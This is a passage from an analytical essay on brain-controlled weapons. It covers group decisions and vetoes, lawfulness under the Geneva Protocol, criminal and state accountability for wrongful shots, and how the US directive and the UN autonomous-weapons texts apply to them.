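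A collaborative BCI combines signals from several people into one decision. Researchers at the University of Essex, among them Davide Valeriani, Caterina Cinel and Riccardo Poli, have tested such systems on tasks like spotting a threat in a video of a dark corridor. Their software estimates each person's confidence from brain activity and behaviour, and gives more weight to the confident answers. The groups did better this way than with ordinary voting.

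The basic benefit of a group is that individual errors average out. Suppose three people each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a target is lawful, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for attacking | Lawful targets attacked | Unlawful targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 80% | 20% |
| At least two of three agree | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| All three agree | 51.2% | 0.8% |

A majority vote among the three people improves both figures. Requiring all three to agree prevents almost all wrongful attacks, but also nearly half of the lawful ones. If all three watch the same blurred video, their errors will not be independent, and the gain will be smaller under either rule.

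When a group pools its decision by majority, the other two members can also outvote a colleague who disagrees, whereas someone with a veto can stop the attack alone. The military lawyer who spotted the friendly markings during the Gettysburg incident was right, but was at first in a small minority. Weighting votes by confidence might help if the person who has noticed something important is also the most certain, but it would make things worse if the others were confidently wrong, as the Rangers were. A pooled system for weapons would therefore still need a separate way for any one member to veto the attack.

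Pooling might be more valuable earlier in the engagement, to pick out images to examine more closely. A mistake at that stage wastes only some attention, and the group has time to discuss disagreements.

### Sending "stop" from brain to brain

A brain-to-brain interface reads a signal from one person's brain and sends it to another's by stimulation. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that researchers have demonstrated a proof of concept, but they expect any military use to be far in the future. They draw on a 2023 article by Sahar Latheef, whose title warns that such links could blur the boundaries of individual responsibility. One proposed use is "silent talk" between soldiers when noise would drown out an order or an enemy might overhear it.

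In principle, a colleague could use the link to send "stop" without speaking. This would shorten only s, the time to signal, and by less than a second, because saying "abort" takes less than a second. The colleague would still need just as long to notice and decide. The message would also pass through a decoder and then a stimulator, and either could fail.

Nobody else on the crew would hear an abort signal sent directly to one person's brain. When a controller calls an abort over the radio, the whole crew hears it, so the sensor operator may catch it if the pilot doesn't. The person receiving a brain signal might also mistake it for their own hesitation, much as the pilot Enemark describes might mistake an AI's conclusions for their own, and hesitation is easier to ignore than an order. A loud tone in the headset would be cheaper and harder to misunderstand.

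### Jamming and false vetoes

Any remedy that relies on a colleague elsewhere needs a working link, and the Tornado battery lacked a good one even without enemy action. For a veto before the command is given, the designer must choose, as with a remote lock on a suit, whether jamming disarms the weapon or removes the colleague's veto.

After launch, however, doing nothing lets the missile continue. Its designers could program it to turn towards a safe spot if it loses contact. That would protect civilians when the link fails by accident, but any target with a jammer could then divert missiles. This is another reason to prefer colleagues close to the weapon.

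A working veto can also stop an attack that should go ahead. Suppose that four colleagues can each veto, that each one wrongly objects to 5% of lawful attacks, and that each one catches half of the wrongful ones. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is

lawful attack: 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

wrongful attack: 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

With one colleague, the figures would be 5% and 50%. Adding people catches many more mistakes but soon blocks a good share of lawful attacks too. The gain would again be smaller if everyone relied on the same picture.

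Whether 19% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false veto. If a Reaper crew has been watching a house for hours, a false veto usually just delays the strike, and the crew can explain its reasons and ask again. If a real ballistic missile is approaching a Patriot battery, there may be no time to ask again, and the people the battery is defending could die. A force could therefore let any colleague stop a planned strike, but limit the veto in missile defence to one or two people who have a separate view of the airspace and regularly practise using the veto.

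## Whether brain-controlled weapons are lawful, and who answers for a wrongful killing

If neither the operator nor a colleague can stop a mistaken attack, the weapon itself may be unlawful, and courts may struggle to hold anyone responsible for the deaths. No treaty specifically bans brain-controlled weapons, so lawyers apply general rules, most of them in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

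### The rules a weapon has to meet

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, military objects, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including taking every feasible step to check that a target is lawful.

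The weapons review applies these rules before anyone uses the weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". States usually keep the results secret. According to *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (Noll, 2014), nine of the Protocol's 158 parties had a formal review procedure. Scholars therefore conduct most of the public debate about brain interfaces.

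White (2008), in *Brave New World*, thought that brain-controlled weapons would most likely be lawful, because neither treaties nor custom ban them and they might hit their targets more accurately than existing drones. Some of the supporting evidence is weak. White notes that nobody was prosecuted for bombing cities in the Second World War, but this shows how seldom states enforced the law, and the Protocol's rules on protecting civilians came later. White also assumes that pilots could control the weapons very accurately. Koecke also asks whether the operator controls the decision to fire.

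### The operator as combatant and part of the weapon

Koecke first argues that a review must cover everything a weapon needs to deliver force, not only the parts that cause injury. A machine gun spinning uncontrollably on a blindly steered vehicle fires the same bullets as one in a soldier's hands, but is far more dangerous to civilians. A review of only the parts that cause injury would miss this difference, and would leave out the BCI because it hurts nobody by itself. In a brain-controlled weapon, the review must also include the operator's brain, because the gun works only for the person connected to it, whereas anyone can fire a captured rifle.

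The operator is thus both a combatant who must obey the law and a component of the weapon system under review. Koecke does not call the operator a weapon, because the soldier can still disconnect and so remains free to act. A soldier reduced to an instrument would lose the status of combatant. Sharp, in *Cognitively Enhanced Humans as Both Warfighters and Weapons of War*, goes further and treats a person merged with an adaptive, brain-like chip as a weapon. Sharp argues that such a weapon would be so dangerous that other states could use force to prevent its construction. This argument depends on speculative abilities, and accepting it could make implant research a ground for war.

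The claim that only one person can operate the weapon is also questionable, because engineers can set up a headset for someone else. The case for a review does not depend on this claim. The decoder turns a brain signal into an order to fire, so a reviewer has to test it with real operators, however the law classifies them.

Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, reach a similar result by asking what each device does. A device that only monitors a soldier's health needs no weapons review, but it may need one if it can also stimulate the brain to change the soldier's performance. A device that sends an AI's threat assessments to the brain may also need a review. Lawyers normally think of a weapon as a tool that carries out a human intention, whereas this kind of device could help form the intention.

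### A deliberate command and an evoked response

In Koecke's active version, the soldier fires the ground vehicle's gun by imagining a button press. This raises no special problem with distinction or proportionality, because the soldier can hesitate and look again. Koecke borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks hostile, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier who waits a moment may realise this. The reactive version could fire as soon as the soldier's brain responded to the sight of a gunman.

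People make errors even with a simpler distinction. Koecke cites a 2017 report by Amar Marathe and colleagues in which participants viewed rapid sequences of images and had to respond to people carrying guns but not to people without them. Median error rates ranged from 5% to 12%, depending on the set-up. Making this distinction without error would not have protected the herdsman, because he was carrying a gun.

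### Why testing beforehand is not enough

An army might reply that it can measure how reliable a soldier's automatic responses are. The soldier would respond to images in a simulator and then judge the same images again without time pressure. If the fast responses nearly always matched the later judgments, the army could argue that the weapon would predictably attack lawful targets and that nobody needed to supervise each shot.

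Koecke rejects this because the duty of constant care continues throughout an operation, so a test beforehand cannot fulfil it. Letting the same soldier decide consciously is also an obvious, safer alternative. An autonomous weapon might one day outperform human judgment, but a reactive BCI can at best match what its operator would have decided.

Koecke adds that the extra speed does not justify the risk, because a ban would slow both sides equally and an army cannot use the pace of battle as an excuse when its own choice of weapons created that pace. This is the weakest part of the argument, because an enemy may ignore the ban and a defender does not choose the speed of an incoming missile. But the military case for the weapon is also weaker than Koecke supposes, because software now detects targets faster than the brain does. The comparison with a conscious decision is stronger, because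 an army could keep any benefit of the brain's response by using it to select images for the soldier to judge.

### Three elements of control

To decide how much control the law requires, Koecke borrows the idea of meaningful human control from the debate on autonomous weapons, though the Protocol does not contain the phrase. Koecke asks whether an operator who intends to attack only lawful targets can do so with reasonable certainty, and applies a model by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik.

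| Element | What it requires of the operator | Koecke's finding for the reactive BCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Understanding the mission, the interface and when one's own responses are unreliable | Achievable through simulation |
| Weaponeering | Choosing whether the weapon suits the situation | Achievable, since the operator can decline to use it or shut it down |
| Context control | Adjusting the weapon's limits during the operation, and supervising and aborting attacks | Only partly achievable: the operator can limit the number of targets but cannot veto a shot |

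The operator of the reactive version cannot veto a shot that their brain has just triggered. Shutting down the link prevents the next shot but not that one, so the operator cannot ensure that the gun fires only at lawful targets. For this reason, Koecke concludes that the reactive version violates distinction and proportionality in normal use and is unlawful from the outset, while the active version is lawful.

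### Weak points in the argument

Koecke's premise that the brain's response comes before awareness has little support. Koecke cites Noll, who cites a 1989 book on philosophy and neuroscience by Patricia Churchland. As discussed earlier, later research disputes this timing, but the conclusion about the veto does not depend on it.

The lack of a veto also results from Koecke's choice of weapon, since a bullet arrives almost at once. If the same brain response launched a missile with a 30-second flight, the operator might have time to steer it away and so satisfy the third element. A gun that displayed its target and waited for confirmation might satisfy it too. The verdict is therefore convincing for reactive weapons that fire immediately and leave no time to abort, but not for every weapon that uses an evoked response.

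A review also doesn't have to end in a complete ban. The words "some or all circumstances" allow a state to prohibit a reactive gun near people but permit it against incoming missiles over the open sea. Koecke acknowledges that other lawyers might treat precaution as a rule for individual attacks rather than for weapons in general. A state could then develop and buy the weapon, but would have to take constant care in using it. This reading of the law is more conventional, but it would leave a difficult judgement to a commander in the field, probably under pressure.

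The largest gap concerns the active BCI. Koecke assumes that the decoder triggers only when the soldier imagines pressing the button, but the implanted click decoder described earlier made more than one false click an hour. A gun with that error rate would fail Koecke's test, because the operator's intention would not reliably determine when it fired. A decoder that acted on the earliest signs of a movement could also take away most of the operator's time to veto the shot. An active BCI is therefore lawful only if it makes very few false commands and leaves time to cancel. A reviewer would need measurements of both, preferably from tired soldiers under stress.

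### Does the law require language?

Noll's earlier argument begins with the case of Leif, a 73-year-old farmer with Parkinson's disease, in a Swedish hospital ward in 2012. When his brain stimulator was on, Leif could walk freely again, but his speech became harder to follow. Noll sees a similar trade-off in weapons that draw on the brain, with armed forces gaining speed but losing language.

Noll separates perceiving a figure, which the brain can do in a fraction of a second, from recognising it as a lawful target, which requires comparing what one sees with legal criteria. Judging proportionality is harder still, because the soldier has to imagine harm that has not yet happened and weigh civilian lives against a military advantage, although the two have no common measure. Noll argues that this takes conscious reasoning in language, which is why commanders consult military lawyers. If a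 weapon acts before conscious thought, that reasoning does not take place. A superior could review every target before the shot, but the review would use up the time the weapon was meant to save.

Noll also imagines a way around the problem, in which researchers would record the brain activity, eye movements and spoken judgements of legal experts during simulated attacks and build software from the patterns. The weapon would then decide routine cases by itself and refer unusual ones to a commander. Noll does not recommend this, because the software would copy the experts' answers without the discussion through which people reach and correct them. The software would also have to recognise unusual cases, and it might classify the case of the man who shot the wolf as routine.

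Koecke replies that soldiers under fire do not reason in words either. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol calls proportionality "a question of common sense and good faith" and allows a fairly broad margin of judgement. Koecke accepts that people might be able to estimate proportionality subconsciously. The reactive weapon is unacceptable because the operator cannot guide, predict or veto the result.

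This is a good answer to the claim that every shot needs an inner debate. Riflemen can fire lawfully without one, partly because much of the reasoning was done beforehand in briefings and rules of engagement. That makes those earlier conversations more important. In a Reaper strike, the lawyer gives advice before the pilot fires, so language can still be part of the decision even if the final command is silent. But a reactive gun that finds its targets in a stream of pictures allows no conversation about the particular person it shoots.

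### A civilian dies and the operator denies firing

A lawful weapon can still kill the wrong person. Lloyd and Lambert's *Neurotechnology & the law* (2026) lists command responsibility and criminal liability among the difficult questions that military neurotechnology raises. Suppose an operator with an implant is watching a village through the camera of an armed ground vehicle. A farmer carrying a spade comes into view. The gun fires and kills the farmer, but the operator denies having given the command.

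| What may have happened | The operator's position | Others who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The operator meant to fire and knew the man was a civilian | Guilty of a war crime | A commander who should have prevented it |
| The operator meant to fire but mistook the spade for a rifle | An honest mistake may be a defence | Planners who neglected precautions |
| The decoder misread the operator's brain signals | No voluntary act | Those who approved the decoder or set its threshold |
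| An attacker inserted a false command | No voluntary act | The attacker, and perhaps those who left the link unprotected |

All four explanations could look the same on the video, which is the accountability problem that Gielas describes.

### The operator

White examines the war crime of wilful killing under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The prosecutor has to prove that the accused acted voluntarily, had a guilty state of mind, and killed someone they knew the Geneva Conventions protected. Other crimes, such as attacking civilians, also require intent.

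The requirement of a voluntary act has two purposes, according to White. It prevents courts from punishing people for bad thoughts alone, and it provides evidence, since nobody else can observe a thought. A witness can see a soldier aim and pull a trigger, but a brain interface removes that movement.

If the operator deliberately imagined pressing the button, a court should be able to treat this as an act, because the operator used the decoder as another soldier would use a finger. A false activation is different, because the operator did nothing on purpose. With a reactive gun, which responds before its user forms a conscious intention, the operator chose to connect to the weapon but not to fire any particular shot. White expects prosecutors to have trouble proving even recklessness in such a case.

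White relies partly on Libet's disputed experiments, but proof would be difficult however those experiments are interpreted. The court must presume the operator innocent, so the prosecutor has to rule out a decoding error. A guilty operator could therefore blame the decoder. The court might also convict an innocent operator because a computer had recorded a command.

A link that also sends information into the brain would complicate the case further, because the operator might have mistaken an AI's label for their own perception. Lubell and Al-Khateeb say that this could undermine the idea of a conscious, voluntary act, whereas criminal law traditionally treats people as either in control of their actions or not. They call for research into whether users can recognise data from an AI, and for training them to do so.

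### A commander who could not have intervened

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out live brain data from soldiers could expand what a commander should have known. A commander who could also influence a soldier's behaviour through the implant might be as responsible as one who gave a direct order.

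No superior could have stopped the shot that killed the farmer once the gun had received the command, so a court could not reasonably blame the commander for failing to stop it. But the court could examine the commander's earlier decisions, such as whether to require an arming switch or to keep using the weapon after previous false shots. A commander who left the gun armed all day, knowing that the decoder gave a false command every half hour, could have foreseen a death. The commander would also have a duty to investigate afterwards.

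White wants people who approve a brain-controlled weapon to be criminally liable if its use creates an unreasonable risk of war crimes. Noll objects that command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed, or might commit, a crime. If nobody can show that the operator had criminal intent, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. Noll adds that when people and machines share the thinking, it becomes unclear who is the superior and who is the subordinate.

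This is a sound objection to using the existing doctrine. But White proposes expanding the doctrine, and the contradiction disappears if commanders answer for their own reckless decision to deploy the weapon. States would have to create that offence before the killing took place because, as White notes, the International Criminal Court may not extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

White also observes that a fully autonomous weapon may be legally simpler, because responsibility falls more clearly on the command that deployed it. A brain interface adds a person who appears to have decided to fire. Commanders and manufacturers could then blame the operator for a shot the operator never intended.

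### The decoder's maker and the state

The decoder's maker would rarely intend anyone's death, so prosecuting it for war crimes would be difficult. Noll reads White as wanting to extend command responsibility to developers too. The case against a company would be strongest if the company had hidden the decoder's error rate or installed an update without retesting the decoder.

A company that had disclosed that its decoder produced two false commands an hour would have a good defence. It could argue that the army chose the threshold and should never have connected such a decoder to a gun.

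A state can be held responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. Holding the state responsible is probably the most promising option when nobody can establish why the gun fired, although it punishes no one.

A claimant would still have to show a violation. The state might argue that a malfunction is not an attack on a civilian. The claimant could answer that sending an unreliable decoder into a village breached the duty of precaution, or that the state had failed to review the weapon properly. Proving either claim would require test records, which the state holds and may refuse to release. Gielas suggests that blurred agency may force a rethinking of both state and individual responsibility.

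### Could brain recordings settle intent?

Gielas proposes using passive BCIs to record stress and mental workload, which could help investigators judge whether an action was deliberate, informed and voluntary. In the farmer's case, they would also need the raw brain signals, the decoder's output and the video, all with exact times. If the gun received a command that the decoder had not sent, the fault or attack occurred between the decoder and the gun.

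Intent is harder to establish. A record that the decoder detected a command only repeats the decoder's own conclusion. Suppose that an operator fires on purpose once in an eight-hour shift, while the decoder produces 14 false commands, as in the earlier estimate. Only one of the 15 recorded commands is intentional, or about 7%. Now suppose that an independent analysis of the raw signals accepts 90% of intentional commands and 10% of false ones. If it accepts the command that killed the farmer, the probability that the operator intended it is

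0.9 / (0.9 + 14 × 0.1) ≈ 39%

This is far too low for a criminal conviction. An arming switch would help much more. At the same error rate, the risk of a false command in a ten-second armed period is about one in 200. If operators fire on purpose in half of these periods, more than 99% of the recorded commands are intentional. A cheap switch could therefore provide better evidence than an elaborate brain recording, as long as the decoder's error rate does not rise sharply in combat.

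Even proof that the operator meant to fire would not establish what the operator believed about the farmer. An error response just after the shot might support the operator's denial, but someone who fired on purpose and then noticed the spade could also produce one.

Continuous recording would severely reduce soldiers' privacy. Gielas warns that it would expose their emotions and intentions, and that others could misuse the data for surveillance or coercion. Soldiers might find it hard to refuse when a superior asks for their consent. The recordings would also capture attacks that an operator considered and rejected. Someone who prepares to fire and then stops has done what the law is meant to encourage, and should not have to justify the abandoned thought to a commander.

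One compromise would be to overwrite the recording every few minutes, save it only after a shot, and allow only independent investigators to open it. The investigators would lose evidence of fatigue that built up over a long shift, but most of the operator's mental life would stay private.

### A captured operator who can still command a weapon

Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and the enemy may not attack them as long as they commit no hostile act. But a soldier cannot put down a brain implant as they would a rifle. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe a soldier who lays down their visible weapons while silently coordinating a strike through an implant. Killing an enemy this way would be perfidy, the war crime of abusing the enemy's trust in the law's protection. If implants became common, captors might suspect every prisoner of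 having one.

Enemark considers a captured pilot whose implant still connects to an armed drone nearby. If the captors could not jam the link, they might reasonably regard the pilot as a continuing threat, and might kill the pilot or remove the implant by force. They might also harm captured pilots whom they wrongly suspected of having an implant.

The danger to prisoners is real, but having an implant does not by itself make it lawful to kill them. Like a prisoner who might seize a guard's gun, a prisoner with an implant loses protection for what they do, not for what they might be able to do. Captors could also move the prisoner out of radio range or into a shielded room or, with a system like the Grenoble suit, take away the external computer that decodes the signals. The problem would be much worse with a future implant that could decode commands inside the body and transmit them over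 long distances.

Lubell and Al-Khateeb recommend an off switch for soldiers' implants. Surrendering soldiers would declare their implants and show that they were inactive, and the captors would check that nothing was transmitting. But armies would be reluctant to reveal enough about their implants for this check. An unconscious soldier could not use the switch, and the implant might keep sending what the soldier saw and heard to headquarters. Lubell and Al-Khateeb therefore suggest that the warring parties agree on a way to deactivate the implants of people who can no longer fight. An enemy could misuse a remote switch as easily as a remote lock on a powered suit.

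An enemy might instead try to disable many implants at once with an electromagnetic pulse. If the pulse caused severe brain damage or extreme pain, it could violate the ban on unnecessary suffering. It might also injure medics and wounded soldiers with implants, although the law protects both.

Captors must also give prisoners medical care, which may be difficult if only the prisoner's own side knows how an implant works. Lubell and Al-Khateeb ask whether captors would have to request this information, possibly through the ICRC, and urge designers to make implants that let other doctors treat the wearer safely. Captors might also be tempted to extract information through the device, which could violate the bans on torture and on experimenting on prisoners. *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture* (Andrew, 2025) lists interrogation among the possible uses of neurotechnology that need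 careful examination. A removable headset would avoid most of these problems, because a captured soldier could hand it over with their weapons.

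## What states' rules say about human control

The general law of armed conflict leaves much to the judgment of whoever reviews a brain-controlled weapon. Some states have written more specific rules for weapons that act partly by themselves, and diplomats at the UN have drafted common ones. Neither the main US policy nor the UN draft mentions brain interfaces, so how they apply to brain-controlled weapons depends on words like "judgment" and "intervention", which the drafters chose with software in mind.

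### The US directive

One of the most detailed national policies is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

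| Type | Definition | Special approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | None |
| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator | Three senior officials, before development and again before use, with some exceptions |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and end an attack before "unacceptable levels of damage" occur | None if it defends bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles; otherwise as above |

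A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A bill in the ETO AGORA database of AI legislation provides for the defense secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

Several of the directive's detailed rules would suit a neural weapon. The interface must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Developers must retest software after changing it, which would presumably include a retrained decoder. The directive calls an attack on people or objects that nobody meant to target an "unintended engagement", and a false activation would usually cause one. However, it requires only that such attacks be reduced to "acceptable levels" and gives no figure, so an army could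 approve a decoder that made one false command a month or one that made one a day.

The directive exempts munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. The exemption makes sense if the operator's hand movements match the operator's intent. A missile steered by brain signals might also qualify, although its decoder could misread that intent throughout the flight.

### A revision with no published result

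On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The reviews should also ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a fast rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

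The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to US policy. The definitions could well change. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, a definition that would clearly include a decoder.

The Pentagon is reorganising to field uncrewed weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star command for these weapons should begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to rapidly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". This does not conflict with the directive, but the officers running the command will have little patience for slow reviews.

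### The UN draft

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on elements of a possible agreement on LAWS.

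The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can recognise, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" at those stages. A system still fits this description if a human set the target's parameters beforehand.

The draft prohibits systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and any use whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. For all other systems and uses, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, and should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that the system can be deactivated "in a timely manner" or can destroy or disable itself. The draft also calls for understandable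 interfaces and measures against automation bias.

The group adopted a changed version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it a week later. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he said that it still characterised these weapons and still required judgement and control, but he did not mention deactivation. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The December draft is therefore only a provisional guide to what states agreed.

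In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group three days before the vote, Bonnie Docherty asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". This disputed detail matters for brain interfaces because, if only the judgment has to be human, a state could argue that software may supply the control. A drone might then satisfy the wording even if its steering software overrode the operator's commands after the operator had approved a target.

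The text has limited legal force. According to a UN transcript of another session, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations.

### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" in a 2022 policy on military AI, which opposes weapons that would operate without such involvement. "Involvement" is looser than "judgement" or "control", since a person can be involved in a decision without making it. In September 2026 Britain welcomed the experts' report and wanted further work to stay within the CCW.

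Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods. Under that approach, a state could declare that a reactive BCI was its chosen form of control.

China welcomed the report and supported developing rules within the convention, but didn't explain in that statement what control should involve. A position paper it submitted to the same talks in 2018 was more specific. It listed five basic characteristics of the weapons China had in mind, including that they operate without human intervention for the entire task and can't be stopped once started. If a weapon must have all five to qualify, any weapon that can be stopped after it starts would be exempt.

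### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. The UN General Assembly had already urged states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. Midway through the conference, the campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections.

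*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, though a dozen states favoured a one-year deadline. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became "an instrument". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" this instrument and to include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three both had been removed.

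The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference did not decide what the instrument will contain, including whether it will prohibit anything.

Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who writes a newsletter for the pro-treaty organisation Lex International, concludes that states will have to seek a treaty elsewhere. The mandate does keep the experts' text under discussion, and states could add something about brain interfaces during the two years of drafting. But the CCW is unlikely to regulate neural weapons soon, because Russia or the United States could still block a binding result in 2028.

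### Three weapons under these texts

Suppose an army built three weapons. The first is a drone whose operator chooses a target and orders the attack with a deliberate mental command. The second is a drone that attacks whatever produces a target response in its operator's brain. The third is a powered suit that begins to raise the wearer's rifle when it detects that the wearer is preparing to move.

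| Weapon | US directive (2023) | UN draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, deliberate command | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Outside the draft, because the operator intervenes |
| Drone, evoked response | Unclear: did the operator "select" the target? | Unclear: is the brain's response an "intervention"? |
| Suit that starts the movement | Probably outside, if the wearer carries an ordinary rifle | Outside, unless the suit itself finds and selects targets |

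The drone that waits for a deliberate command seems easy to classify as long as the command is the operator's, which is an assumption behind both texts. If the decoder issues a command by mistake, the operator has not chosen anything. Under the directive, this would be a failure that the developers should have made less likely. The UN draft would not apply, because the designers built the drone to wait for a person.

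Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on the command. An operator who selects one formation of tanks for a drone to attack is using a semi-autonomous weapon, but an operator who orders the drone to attack any tank it finds is using an autonomous one. The operator could give either order with the same brain signal, by making a single choice from a menu.

The directive is ambiguous about the drone that relies on its operator's evoked response. It defines target selection as "identification" of a target for engagement, and the brain's response to a picture might count as identification. But it also says that the operator must keep control over "the decision to select" targets, and an evoked response is not a decision. The second reading is more convincing, and it would require senior officials to review the drone. Under the first reading, an army could avoid that review simply by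 connecting a person to the weapon.

The UN description does not cover the suit, because the suit does not identify or select targets. The directive does not cover the suit either, because it excludes unguided munitions, which include rifle bullets, and systems that are not weapons. Yet the suit could fire a shot that its wearer was about to cancel. Only the general law would apply, including the weapons review, and a reviewer might never see the suit if the army bought it as equipment for carrying loads.

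### Does a reacting brain intervene?

The UN draft does not define "intervention". An army could argue that the operator of a reactive drone intervenes in every attack, because the drone cannot fire without a response from that person's brain. The operator also chose to connect and can disconnect.

But something can be a necessary part of a mechanism without being a decision. If a gun fired whenever its owner's heart rate jumped, it could not fire without the owner's heart, but hardly anyone would say that the owner intervened in the shot. The choice to connect is also weak evidence of intervention, because someone chooses to switch on an ordinary autonomous weapon too, and the draft does not treat that choice as intervention in its attacks.

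A P300 carries more information than a heartbeat because it partly reflects how the brain has evaluated a picture, so the comparison is not exact. But the draft calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, and recognising a figure with a rifle is only the first step in that assessment. Koecke's finding that such an operator cannot veto the shot also suggests that a P300 response falls short of what the draft calls for.

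The practical consequences also favour a strict reading of "human intervention". The draft's safeguards apply only to weapons that work without it. If an evoked response counted as intervention, the reactive drone would fall outside the draft. Adding a person who decides nothing would then free its makers from having to limit the drone's area and duration of operation or provide a means of deactivating it.

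States could prevent this with one sentence defining intervention as a deliberate human decision about a particular attack. The reactive drone would then count as an autonomous weapon, and the safeguards would apply to it. The definition would not solve the problem with the suit, which needs a separate rule, for example that no device may start a movement that fires a weapon until the wearer has started it.

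### No right for a colleague to stop an attack

None of these texts requires that a colleague be able to stop an attack. The directive comes closest with its category of operator-supervised weapons, but it does not require every weapon to be supervised, and one that nobody supervises can still pass the senior review. The directive also gives the power to intervene to "operators", meaning people who operate the weapon, which does not include a lawyer or analyst who has spotted a child.

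Two of the directive's other provisions give human control a little more support. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commanders intended, it must end the attack or request more input from the operator. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Neither provision specifies how quickly these steps must happen or who must take them.

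The UN draft's provision on deactivation has similar gaps. It does not specify who should control deactivation, and a self-destruct mechanism that works without any person would satisfy it. Deactivation also differs from an abort because it does not stop a shot already fired.

The timing condition for colleagues described earlier could make "timely" precise. A rule could require developers to measure, for each weapon, how long a colleague needs to stop an attack and how long the weapon takes to have its effect. If a weapon left too little time, a colleague would need to be able to veto the attack before the command.

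Such a rule protects the operator as well as the target, because a second person can stop the weapon if the decoder misreads what the operator wants. The objection is that armies have never needed a colleague's consent for an ordinary rifle shot, but a rifleman's finger on the trigger is good evidence of what the rifleman wants. Missile defence would need an exception, for the same reasons that made the Patriot unusable under outside approval.

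### Banning some brain interfaces

Few diplomats have considered any of this. Mantellassi and Madziwa found that UN discussions of neurotechnology had mostly concerned human rights and ethics, and that the subject had come up only briefly in a Security Council briefing that Switzerland organised in 2024. They expect neural control of weapons to complicate the experts' talks because it may change what people understand by human control. They consider entirely new agreements premature, though they cite a 2020 article by Filippa Lentzos and Isobel Butorac whose title calls for a treaty on thought-controlled weapons.

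Gielas proposes narrow bans modelled on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before such lasers were in widespread use. The protocol covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It does not cover other military lasers, such as rangefinders and target designators, that might blind someone by accident.

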